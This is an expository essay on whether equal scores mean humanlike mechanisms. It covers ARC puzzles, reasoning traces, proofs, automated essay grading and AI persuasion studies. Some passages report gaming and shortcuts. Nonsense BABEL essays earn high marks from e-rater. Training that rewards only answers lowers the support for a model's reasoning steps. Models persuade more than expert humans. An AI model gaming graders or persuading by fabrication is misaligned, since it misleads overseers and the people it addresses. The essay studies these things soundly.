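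Accuracy also exaggerated the difference between two of the models. Beger and colleagues ran 48 of the tasks three times, with digits and no tools. On these, o3 was right 74.3% of the time and Claude 61.1%, yet they stated the intended rule almost equally often, 59.9% and 59.0%. Claude scored lower partly because some of its correct grids were in the wrong format. Accepting such grids would raise its score on all 480 tasks from 60.2% to 72.5%. Part of o3's remaining lead probably comes from unintended rules that happened to work, and the lead would shrink on puzzles where those rules fail.

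On images, accuracy understates how often the models find the intended rule. With tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks but produced correct grids for only 29.2%. Claude stated it for 14.4% and solved 6.9%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% and solved 5.8%. In about half of the tasks where o3 had the intended rule, it still got the grid wrong. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place, and the team found such visual errors in about half of o3's answers. The carrying procedure with a two-digit display failed in the same way, since it could add but couldn't show the total. Code gave o3 access to image-processing libraries, which probably explains why its score rose from 5.6% to 29.2%. Better vision should therefore raise these scores further, even if the models became no better at finding rules.

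### How well the comparison with people holds up

The contrast between o3's 27% and the human 7% is uncertain because about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If we leave those out, the human figure rises to about 9%. If all of them missed the intended concept, it would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's. That is unlikely, but the data can't exclude it. The comparison covers only correct answers because the earlier study collected no rules for people's wrong grids.

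People and models also received different inputs. Nobody has tested whether people who saw 3, 5, 8 instead of three colours would use the order of the numbers, though some surely would. The different inputs also complicate the team's finding that people's rules more often contain words such as "shape" and "object", while the models' rules more often contain words such as "cell", "row" and "value". Anyone who reads a puzzle as rows of digits is likely to describe it in those terms.

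Beger and colleagues reply that they are criticizing other people's inference that high scores on the digit version show humanlike abstraction. The reply works for that purpose, because if a quarter of the correct answers come with an unintended rule, we can't conclude from the score that the model is using the intended rules, whatever people would do with digits. But the study does not show how much of the difference between people and models would remain if both had the same input.

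Classifying the rules also takes judgement. When four raters independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of raters agreed on about 85% of them on average. Across three runs, a model's rule fell into the same class every time for only about 55% of the tasks, so "Claude's rule" for a puzzle means the rule it gave in one run. However, the output grid did follow the stated rule in more than 90% of the cases the team checked.

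People misread these puzzles too. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 of the original ARC puzzles to 260 people, who had up to three attempts at each puzzle and received feedback after every attempt. A supervised group of 40 solved about 90%, and an online group of 220 solved about 80%. Wrong answers were often identical across participants, which suggests that many people had settled on the same unintended or incorrect rule. A model's use of a wrong rule therefore doesn't by itself show that its mechanism is non-human. Stronger evidence would be wrong rules that people almost never think of, such as sorting shapes by the arbitrary numbers assigned to their colours.

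### Changing the symbols and keeping the problem

If a solver relies on features that ought not to matter, changing those features should lower its score. Researchers had tried this with analogies before the ConceptARC study. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 surpassed human accuracy on three of four tests of analogical reasoning and came close on the fourth. One test used letter strings. For example, if abc changes to abd, what should pqrs change to? The usual answer is pqrt, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

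*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes how Melanie Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis then changed the alphabet. In some problems they reordered certain letters, and in others they replaced the letters with symbols such as % and &. For example, if *t* and *m* trade places, the letter after *s* is *m*. A solver that understands the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet" can then change pqrs to pqrm, but one that has only learned that *t* follows *s* will still answer pqrt.

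People solved the altered problems about as well as the originals, while GPT-3 and the later GPT models that Mitchell and Lewis tested did substantially worse on the altered ones. Variants of two other tests, one with grids of digits and one with short stories, mostly showed the same pattern. For those models, the human-level score on the original problems did not extend to problems that people treat as equivalent. The reason is less clear, because the altered alphabet also requires finding the next item in an unfamiliar list. A model could see the analogy and still fail at this step, although people managed it.

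Those models are several generations old, and their failures say little about current ones. Beger and colleagues ran a similar check on a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though with ARC puzzles instead of letter strings. They replaced the ten digits with ten symbols (0 became !, 1 became ?, and so on), left everything else alone and ran each version twice:

| Puzzle set | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
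| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The team suspects that training on ARC puzzles has fitted the model to the usual digits, and that it may be using numerical shortcuts like those in ConceptARC. Either would explain the drop in score, but the model might also read rows of punctuation less accurately. Asking the model to state its rules in both versions would help separate these explanations. If numerical shortcuts are responsible, rules about the order or size of the numbers should be common with digits and disappear with symbols. GPT-5.2 still kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score, so most of its success there did not depend on the digits.

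### ARC scores at the end of 2026

Scores have since risen sharply. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the year's ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25% on puzzles that the organisers keep private. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. The newest benchmark in the series, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has scored 100% on it.

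That 100% depends on the harness, the software that surrounds the model and passes the game to it. The harness used for that score lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next. With the standard harness, which the organisers use to compare companies on equal terms, the same model scored 70.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after engineers let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations. People remember their earlier reasoning as they play, so the harness that lets the model do the same is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, even if the standard one is better for comparing models with each other.

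The new results are better evidence of general ability than the older ones. Private puzzles rule out memorised answers. A static puzzle tests a rule only once, but a player who has misunderstood the rules of a game will usually find out within a few moves. An unintended rule that works once by luck is much less likely to work through a whole series of levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that the slightly earlier GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

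Higher scores on the ARC benchmarks are not better evidence of a human mechanism. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra turned the ARC-AGI-3 games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Several copies of a language model write and test small programs that transform the grids, which few people would do to solve a puzzle, and a further stage inspects and revises their answers.

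Checking a program against the demonstrations also doesn't show whether its rule is the intended one, because an unintended rule can reproduce them perfectly too. Only the test grid can separate the two, and the density rule showed that it doesn't always do so. Entries that score around 90% must be finding rules that work on most test grids. But the leaderboards count correct grids and completed levels, so they don't show whether current models still rely on unintended rules as often as o3 did.

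At lower scores, different mechanisms have clearly produced similar results. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver with no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. They call that on par with the top three entries of 2025, but those entries were scored on the private puzzles, so the comparison is loose. When they combined their solver with the neural network that won in 2025, the two did better together than either did alone, so each solved some puzzles the other missed.

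### Correct answers with unsupported steps

A puzzle rule is a single sentence. Many reasoning tasks instead produce a trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and graders can check each step. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, gave ten models questions that can be answered from supplied passages. Some questions required combining facts from several encyclopedia articles, and others came from logic exams. A step counts as supported if the passages state it or if it follows validly from them. (Pham and colleagues call such a step "faithful", but they mean faithful to the passages, not to the model's own computation.)

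Suppose a model is asked which country a film's director was born in. The passage gives the birthplace as Lyon, but the model writes that the director was born in Paris and concludes "France". The answer matches the answer key, so it gets full marks. The same error would produce a wrong answer if the question asked for the city, or if the passage gave the birthplace as Geneva and the model still wrote Paris.

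Human annotators checked 2,044 steps in 437 traces from GRACE. Of the traces with at least one unsupported step, 49.5% still ended in the correct answer. The rate was similar for the logic questions (47.3%) and the encyclopedia questions (51.6%).

The figure is the proportion of flawed traces that end correctly, so it doesn't mean that half of all correct answers rest on bad reasoning. Suppose 100 of 1,000 traces contain an unsupported step, and 50 of those end correctly. If 850 of the other 900 are also correct, only 50 of the 900 correct answers, or under 6%, come from flawed traces. The 437 traces are also unusually difficult. Pham and colleagues chose them because three AI judges had disagreed about them, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common unsupported steps are in ordinary use. And some unsupported steps are harmless asides that the answer doesn't depend on.

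Even so, the final answer was a poor test of the steps in these traces, because about half of the flawed traces still ended in a correct answer. Larger models produced fewer unsupported steps. Annotators judged an average of 43.7% of steps unsupported in the five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with 23.8% in the three with 27 to 35 billion.

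Pham and colleagues also tested what happens when training rewards only the final answer. They trained three sizes of an open model, Qwen3, in two ways. In the first, the model earned a reward for correct answers. In the second, it earned an additional reward for supported steps. For the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, the results were:

| Training | Score on encyclopedia questions | Step support, first AI judge | Step support, second AI judge |
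|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 17.7 | 67.7 | 68.2 |
| Reward for answers | 39.1 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Reward for answers and steps | 40.1 | 74.6 | 74.1 |

In the smallest model, rewarding answers more than doubled the score but made the steps slightly worse. Someone who saw only the score would have concluded that the model had become much better at reasoning. The largest of the three models showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, but in the middle one, support for the steps rose slightly. So training on answers doesn't always make the steps worse, but a higher score doesn't guarantee better steps. Adding the reward for steps improved both measures at every size, which suggests that training can improve the steps without lowering the score.

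### Final answers compared with proofs

In mathematics, a correct final answer has little value without a valid argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) therefore tests models on proofs. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks, including writing proofs, finding errors and filling in missing steps. The problems are in pure logic, so knowing facts or famous theorems doesn't help, and the notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt. A program checks every step, ignoring small notation slips and reporting the first real error.

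Models that look alike on final answers can differ greatly on proofs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compare three models on MATH 500, a widely used set of mathematics problems with short answers, and on one of ProofGrid's basic proof-writing tasks:

| Model | MATH 500, final answers | ProofGrid, basic proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

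The three models score within four points of each other on MATH 500, but their scores on the proofs span 59 points. Models that got about 90% of final answers right thus wrote anywhere from a third of the proofs correctly to nearly all of them. Gemini now does about as well on proofs as on final answers, at least on this basic task.

OpenAI's o4-mini is a more extreme case. It reportedly scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, slightly beating o3. On one of ProofGrid's harder proof-writing tasks, it scored 6% and o3 scored 22%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest that knowledge from training helps models much more on competition problems than on ProofGrid. That is plausible, but the two tests also use different problems and notation. A cleaner comparison would grade the answer and the proof on the same problem. Without that, the low score mainly shows that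 success at competition mathematics did not carry over to unfamiliar formal proofs. The model may still have reached its AIME answers by sound reasoning.

ProofGrid contains a better-controlled comparison because it can present the same inference in two settings. Models often wrote proofs containing an invalid step, then rejected that step when they saw it alone. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and find high levels of it even in the best models they tested, including those that scored well on the individual tasks. The models also often chose a sensible overall strategy for a proof but made mistakes carrying it out.

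The instability suggests that these models could recognise a valid inference but did not reliably apply that ability while writing. Mathematicians also make slips that they would catch on rereading, so the instability is not a sign of a non-human mechanism. However, it makes a high score on judging single inferences weak evidence that a model's own longer proofs will be valid.

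## Essay grading and agreement reached through proxies

An essay has no answer key, so people who build automated essay graders test them mainly by comparing their grades with those of human readers. In the 1960s, one of the first such graders agreed with human readers about as well as they agreed with each other. Its developer acknowledged that a program could do this while processing language quite differently from a person.

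### Project Essay Grade

Ellis Page started Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. Clerks typed school essays onto punched cards, and a computer counted features of the text. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes the approach using two invented words. A "trin" is an intrinsic quality that a reader cares about, such as aptness of word choice. A "prox" is something a computer can measure that approximates a trin, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Today people use "proxy" for a measurable feature that correlates with a quality without being that quality.

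In the first trial, at least four teachers independently judged each of 272 high-school essays, and the program measured 30 proxes. These are some of the correlations with the teachers' overall judgement, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one:

| Prox | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of the essay in words | 0.32 |
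| Average sentence length | 0.04 |
| Spelling errors | −0.21 |
| Common words | −0.48 |

The program then combined the proxes by regression. It predicted each grade as a weighted sum,

grade = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*₃₀*x*₃₀

where each *x* is a prox and the weights *b* are those that bring the predictions closest to the teachers' grades. Together the 30 proxes correlated with the teachers' combined judgement at 0.71.

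For a fairer test, Page fitted the weights on 138 essays and applied them to 138 others by different students. He published the correlations among five "judges" of the second set, four teachers and the computer, without saying which was which. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and each judge's average correlation with the other four was between 0.50 and 0.57. So the computer agreed with the teachers about as well as they agreed with one another.

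Counting commas and long words can work this well partly because writing skills tend to go together. A student who knows many uncommon words has probably read a lot, and is likely to build better arguments too. It also works because the teachers agreed only moderately with each other.

Suppose that half the variation in each teacher's grades comes from a judgement all teachers share and half from personal taste. Any two teachers' grades then correlate at 0.5, and each teacher's grades correlate with the shared judgement at √0.5, or about 0.71. If a machine's grades also correlate with the shared judgement at 0.71, and its errors are unrelated to the teachers' tastes, its grades will correlate with each teacher's at 0.71 × 0.71, or about 0.5. The machine then agrees with a teacher as well as another teacher does, even though it misses half of the variation in the shared judgement. If the teachers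 disagreed more, the machine could miss more of that variation and still match them.

Critics told Page that a computer might grade mechanics but would surely fail on creativity. In 1966, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, and each essay received eight ratings per trait. After a correction for overfitting, the correlation between the predictions from the same 30 proxes and the teachers' ratings was 0.66 for creativity, 0.68 for ideas and 0.64 for mechanics. None of the proxes measures originality. Teachers who thought well of an essay probably rated it highly on most traits, so whatever predicted one rating predicted the others.

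Page acknowledged that his programs had largely ignored word order, which matters a great deal to a human reader. Shuffling the words within each sentence would leave most of the counts, and therefore most of the grade, unchanged. He thought this acceptable because at that stage he aimed to simulate the teachers' ratings without much concern for how they arose. He had succeeded by that standard. In 1967 he reported that his newest programs apparently did better than the individual expert teacher.

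### Measuring agreement with kappa

Correlation takes no account of strictness. A grader who takes a point off every essay still correlates perfectly with one who doesn't. Most recent studies therefore report quadratic weighted kappa, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, found to be the most common measure in their review. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For a scale with *k* grades,

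κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ),  where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)² / (*k* − 1)²

*O*ᵢⱼ is the share of essays that got grade *i* from the first rater and *j* from the second. *E*ᵢⱼ is the share we would expect if each rater gave the same number of each grade but assigned them to essays at random. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ makes a three-point disagreement count nine times as much as a one-point disagreement. The factor (*k* − 1)² cancels out, so kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between the raters' grades to the average squared difference expected by chance.

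Suppose two people and a machine each grade eight essays from 1 to 4, and the machine grades only by length. A ninth essay is long and makes no sense.

| Essay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Rater B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Machine | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

On the first eight essays, A and B differ by one point twice, so their average squared difference is 2/8, or 0.25. To find the chance level, we pair each of A's eight grades with each of B's. The average squared difference over those 64 pairs is 2, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/2 = 0.875. The machine also differs from A by one point twice, but its grades are slightly more spread out than B's, which raises the chance level to 2.25 and kappa to 1 − 0.25/2.25 = 0.889. Judged by kappa, a machine that only measures length agrees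 with A a little better than B, a human reader, does.

Both people give the ninth essay a 1, and the machine gives it a 4. With all nine essays included, kappa between A and B rises to 0.90, while kappa between A and the machine falls to 0.52. The machine's method has not changed, but the set now includes an essay whose length is a poor guide to its quality.

Long nonsense essays have to be fairly common before they lower kappa noticeably. If we made 1,000 copies of each of the first eight essays and added one long nonsense essay, the machine's kappa would still be 0.888. A machine that grades by length alone can therefore get a high kappa on ordinary student essays, but that kappa could drop quickly once students learned that longer essays got higher grades.

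### Nonsense essays with top marks

In 2014 Les Perelman, who had directed writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out with three undergraduates to produce essays of that kind. They met once a week for four weeks and built the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language (BABEL) Generator, which turns one to three keywords into grammatical-looking gibberish full of long, rare words (Perelman, 2020, *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*). One essay includes the question "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?"

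Perelman submitted the essays to a practice website for the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an American test for admission to graduate school. The site used e-rater, a scoring program from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the exam. Like Page's program, e-rater feeds measurable features of an essay into a regression fitted to human grades. All 38 essays that received a score got at least a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6, and 16 got a 6. Some of the essays also received comments praising a "clear and insightful position".

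The scores also rose with length. In the full results on Perelman's page *BABEL Generator*, the four essays that scored only 4 were the shortest, all under 540 words. Of the 16 that scored 6, 14 had more than 950 words. Perelman made the longest essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. The essays were meaningless, so they had the proxies for good writing without the quality those proxies stood for. He compares the proxies to a house full of bookshelves, whose owner is probably well read, although anyone can buy books by the foot.

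ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor then repeated the test on a much larger scale in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), generating more than 100,000 BABEL essays for five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. A 2016 version with an added measure of coherence gave lower scores on several tasks, though still much higher than the essays deserved. The researchers attribute the high scores to the many features BABEL essays share with good writing, such as varied sentences, transition words and no spelling errors. The regression adds up these features without checking whether a real essay would combine them in that way.

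Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a separate classifier to recognise the unusual combinations. It correctly separated BABEL essays from genuine ones in all 41,260 test essays. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human raters had given nearly all of those a score of 1 or marked them as unscorable. In an important exam, a flagged essay goes to a human reader. The GRE already had another safeguard. A person also scored every essay, and a second person stepped in when the first person's score differed from e-rater's.

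Perelman answers that no student could run BABEL in an exam room, so the classifier solves a problem that doesn't exist. Students can, however, memorise long words and pad their essays. The evidence on how well that works is mixed. Bejar and colleagues at ETS replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90% of the scores stayed the same. But 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay. Other ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human raters did, and suggested that coaching schools there may teach students to memorise long passages. The resulting text would be well written but partly off topic, which a human reader is more likely to notice than e-rater.

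The classifier closes the loophole that BABEL exposed, but it leaves the scoring regression unchanged, so a student who pads a genuine essay with memorised phrases may pass the check and still get the extra marks. ETS also tried measuring how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. BABEL essays scored much lower than genuine ones on four of the five tasks, but the scores overlapped considerably on the fifth, which asks students to compare two sources. Word relatedness is an imperfect proxy for whether an essay makes sense, though a better one than word length.

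### Language models that nobody trained to grade

Engineers fit programs such as e-rater to human grades, so a high kappa partly reflects the fitting. A general-purpose language model can now grade essays without being fitted to any human grades. If such a model agreed closely with human readers, it would be harder to attribute that agreement to weights chosen to produce it, but in many studies these models don't agree closely with human readers.

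Li and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of language models as essay graders, published between January 2022 and August 2025. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.00 to 0.97. Many values fell below 0.70, the minimum that testing researchers often want before using a machine grader. One study alone reported values from 0.03 to 0.59, depending on the model, the instructions and the essays. The reviewers did not calculate an average because the studies measured and reported agreement in too many different ways. Some studies also trained their models further on graded essays, and the reports were often too unclear to distinguish these from studies that only gave the models instructions.

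*LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini and from Llama 2 to Llama 4 Scout, received a rubric and an essay and had to give a grade with an explanation. The essays came from two public collections: ASAP, which has essays by American school students, each graded by two human raters, and DREsS, which has essays by undergraduates learning English. On ASAP, the two human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.72, while no model got above 0.30 with either of them. On DREsS, which has only one human score per essay, the best model reached 0.34.

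The first premise of the argument from equal scores is that the system matches humans, which is false for these models. They avoided extreme grades, giving weak essays higher grades than human raters did and strong essays lower ones. When the researchers read the essays with the largest disagreements, they found that the models tended to overrate short, undeveloped essays that at least addressed the question. The models also marked down long, well-developed essays for minor errors. Every essay with the maximum human score contained at least one error that a grammar checker could find, so the human raters must have been willing to overlook some errors.

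GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini agreed with the first human rater almost equally on one ASAP task, with kappas of 0.15 and 0.16, but different parts of their written feedback predicted their grades. Praise for the essay's ideas was by far the best predictor of GPT-4.1's grades, while criticism of style predicted GPT-5 mini's grades as well as praise for ideas did. The feedback may not reflect how either model arrived at its grade, but the comparison gives no reason to think that two graders with the same kappa judge essays by the same criteria.

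### Strictness and the order of essays

A low kappa can mean that a model ranks essays wrongly or that it grades too strictly. On one ASAP task, Llama 3's grades had a correlation of 0.57 with the first rater's, but a kappa of only 0.30. In the eight-essay example, a grader who always gave one point less than rater A (on a scale that allowed a 0) would rank the essays exactly as A does but have a kappa of only 0.71.

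The difference is clearest when people and models grade separate traits. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models. The best was Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which beat a version almost six times its size. It reached a kappa of 0.60 when it gave American school essays a single overall grade. On a second collection, by learners of English, it graded six traits from 1 to 5. Here are its results with instructions that listed only the names of the traits:

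| Trait | Kappa with human score | Average difference from human score |
|---|---|---|
| Cohesion | 0.57 | −0.12 |
| Syntax | 0.41 | −0.48 |
| Vocabulary | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Phraseology | 0.25 | −0.74 |
| Conventions | 0.22 | −1.05 |
| Grammar | 0.20 | −1.04 |

Kucia and colleagues think the model concentrates on formal correctness, while human raters are lenient about grammar as long as the message is clear. This difference in strictness does explain much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. From the averages and spreads they report, we estimate that adding about one point to each of the model's grammar scores would raise the kappa for grammar from 0.20 to roughly 0.5. The model and the human raters rank essays by grammar more similarly than the low kappa suggests, but the model grades much more strictly.

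Correcting for a model's strictness doesn't always raise its agreement with human markers by much. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, to mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. Claude was the strictest, and adding 3.9 points to each of its marks out of 100 raised its overall kappa only from 0.39 to 0.46.

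The main problem was that all three models gave marks too close to the middle. When human markers put two assignments ten points apart, the models put them only 2.5 to 3 points apart on average. A second human marker would also narrow the gap somewhat. If two markers correlate at 0.6 and use the same range of marks, assignments ten points apart for one will be about six points apart for the other. The models narrowed the gap much more than that, and as a group they undermarked first-class work by nearly 12 points and overmarked work below 50 by a similar amount. Stretching their marks to cover the human range improved kappa but increased the average error, because it also magnified the marks that were wrong.

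Agreement also varied widely between universities. The best kappa was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan, even though the models and the form of the instructions were the same. At Cambridge, the strongest single model correlated with the human marks at 0.67, within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that an earlier study found between pairs of human markers on compulsory psychology units. A test at Cambridge alone might have led someone to call the models human-level markers, but the result would not have carried over to the other two universities.

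### What the marks depend on

Corsi and colleagues also measured 33 surface features of each assignment, such as word count, vocabulary and sentence structure. These features and the university together explained 38.5% of the variation in the three models' average marks, but only 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Averaging makes the models' marks easier to predict because it removes some of the differences between them, but the figure for each model alone was still between 32 and 37%.

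Human marks are also noisier, which lowers the share of their variation that any set of features can explain. But noise could account for the whole difference only if human markers correlated with one another at about 0.3 to 0.35, well below the range for compulsory units. The models' marks therefore probably depended more on surface features, or on something closely related. For instance, the models tended to give higher marks to essays with complex sentences, but complex sentences made no detectable difference to the human marks.

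On 63% of assignments, the three models' marks were also either all above or all below the human mark. Corsi and colleagues take this as evidence of a shared bias. The models did all tend to mark towards the middle, but some of the overlap may come from errors in the human marks. Each assignment had only one official human mark, and if that mark was too low, three accurate models would all appear to have marked too high. Agreement among the models doesn't confirm that their marks are right, and it was highest at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers.

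The rubric's effect on the models is another hint that they reach their marks differently from the human markers. The human markers worked from their universities' published criteria. Giving the models the full rubric improved none of them and made Gemini's marks clearly less accurate, and the instructions that worked best for Claude and Gemini included no rubric. Like Centaur, which often fits people's choices without the task instructions, these models did not need the criteria that people had used. Kucia and colleagues, however, found that the full rubric helped their best model when the model gave one overall grade, but mostly hurt when it graded several traits at once.

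Human raters may also rely on proxies, since their grades correlate with them. In the study by Kucia and colleagues, human grades for the American school essays correlated with length at 0.71, compared with 0.47 for the best model. On the essays by learners of English, the correlation was higher for the model (0.33) than for people (0.18). In the British assignments, a combination of length and information density best predicted both human and machine marks.

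Kucia and colleagues interpret the first pair of figures to mean that the model follows the rubric more closely, while people confuse length with quality. That is possible, but longer essays often contain more developed arguments, so human readers may be rewarding development rather than length. Mathew and colleagues found that models overrate short, undeveloped essays, which fits this second explanation better.

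Correlations with length can't show whether a grader rewards length or development, because the two mostly rise together in ordinary essays. BABEL essays separate them because they are long but develop nothing. A human reader who tends to favour long essays would still reject one that doesn't make sense. All three studies of language models used student essays, so they don't show how the models would grade such nonsense.

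## Persuasion by different means with similar effects

Researchers score a persuasive message by its effect on other people, usually by asking for their opinion after they have read it or talked with its author. This is less direct than scoring an automated essay grade, which can be compared with a human grade. In many experiments, models and people have been about equally persuasive, even though their arguments read quite differently.

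### Scoring a change of opinion

The simplest measure of persuasion is the change in someone's opinion. Suppose people rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chat with a model that argues for it, and then rate it again. If their average rises from 40 to 52, it has moved 12 points. Some people might have changed their rating anyway, perhaps because they gave the question more thought the second time. Most large studies therefore add a control group, whose members chat about something unrelated. If that group also starts at 40 and ends at 42, the persuasive effect is 52 − 42, or 10 points.

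In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had participants debate either another person or GPT-4, with sides assigned at random. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. Those who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's view, on average. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people persuaded themselves by stating their own case first. Even a fairly persuasive opponent could therefore leave people less convinced of the opponent's view than before, so it is more useful to compare people who faced different opponents.

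Neither kind of score records the persuader's method. If two leaflets about a bus lane each raise support by five points, they get the same score, even if one gives the correct number of accidents on the road and the other gives a number its author made up.

### How well models do against people

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. It compared the persuasiveness of models and people using Hedges' *g*, which is the models' average minus the people's average, divided by the standard deviation and slightly corrected for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the models' advantage would be half a point, with an interval from about −1.2 to 2.3 points.

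The 12 estimates behind that average vary widely. About three quarters of the variation reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so models were probably more persuasive than humans in some settings and less persuasive in others. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Hölbling and colleagues considered several factors together, models did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, but 12 estimates are too few to separate the effects of those factors reliably.

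The debate experiment shows how much the setting can matter. In some debates, GPT-4 received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, gender and political affiliation. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the published version of the study, had 900 participants. It reports that the odds of higher agreement after the debate were 81.2% higher when people debated GPT-4 with these facts than when they debated a human (95% interval 26.0 to 160.7%). If 40% of people reached some level of agreement after debating a person, about 55% would reach it after debating GPT-4 with these facts. In the earlier version of the study, GPT-4 without the personal facts raised the odds by 21.3% compared with a human, which could easily have been chance.

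Newer models have outperformed human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran live text conversations about British policies without telling participants whether their partner was human. The models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, moved opinions further than every human group tested. Their lead was 8.2 points over ordinary online workers, 5.6 over the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 4.6 over elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

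The models also averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models no longer led debaters who had since received coaching (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). So whether current models are "human-level" persuaders in text depends on how much and how fast the researchers let them write.

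### How the arguments differ

Carrasco-Farré (2024), in *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?*, compared the writing behind an earlier tie. In an experiment at Anthropic, people rated their agreement with a claim, read a short argument for it and rated it again. Claude 3 Opus was about as persuasive as the human writers. Carrasco-Farré analysed 1,251 responses from that experiment: 672 to Claude's arguments, 522 to human ones and 57 from a control group. These are the averages for the arguments:

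| Measure | Claude 3 Opus | People |
|---|---|---|
| US school grade needed to read the text | 13.26 | 12.16 |
| Variety of vocabulary (perplexity) | 111.39 | 102.69 |
| Moral language | 12.09 | 9.91 |
| Sentiment, where 0 is neutral | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The reading grade rises with the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. Adding about three words to every sentence would raise it by 1.1 grades. Perplexity is higher when a text uses many different words and uses them about equally often. Claude's arguments were somewhat harder to read, had a more varied vocabulary and contained more moral language, but were no more positive or negative in tone.

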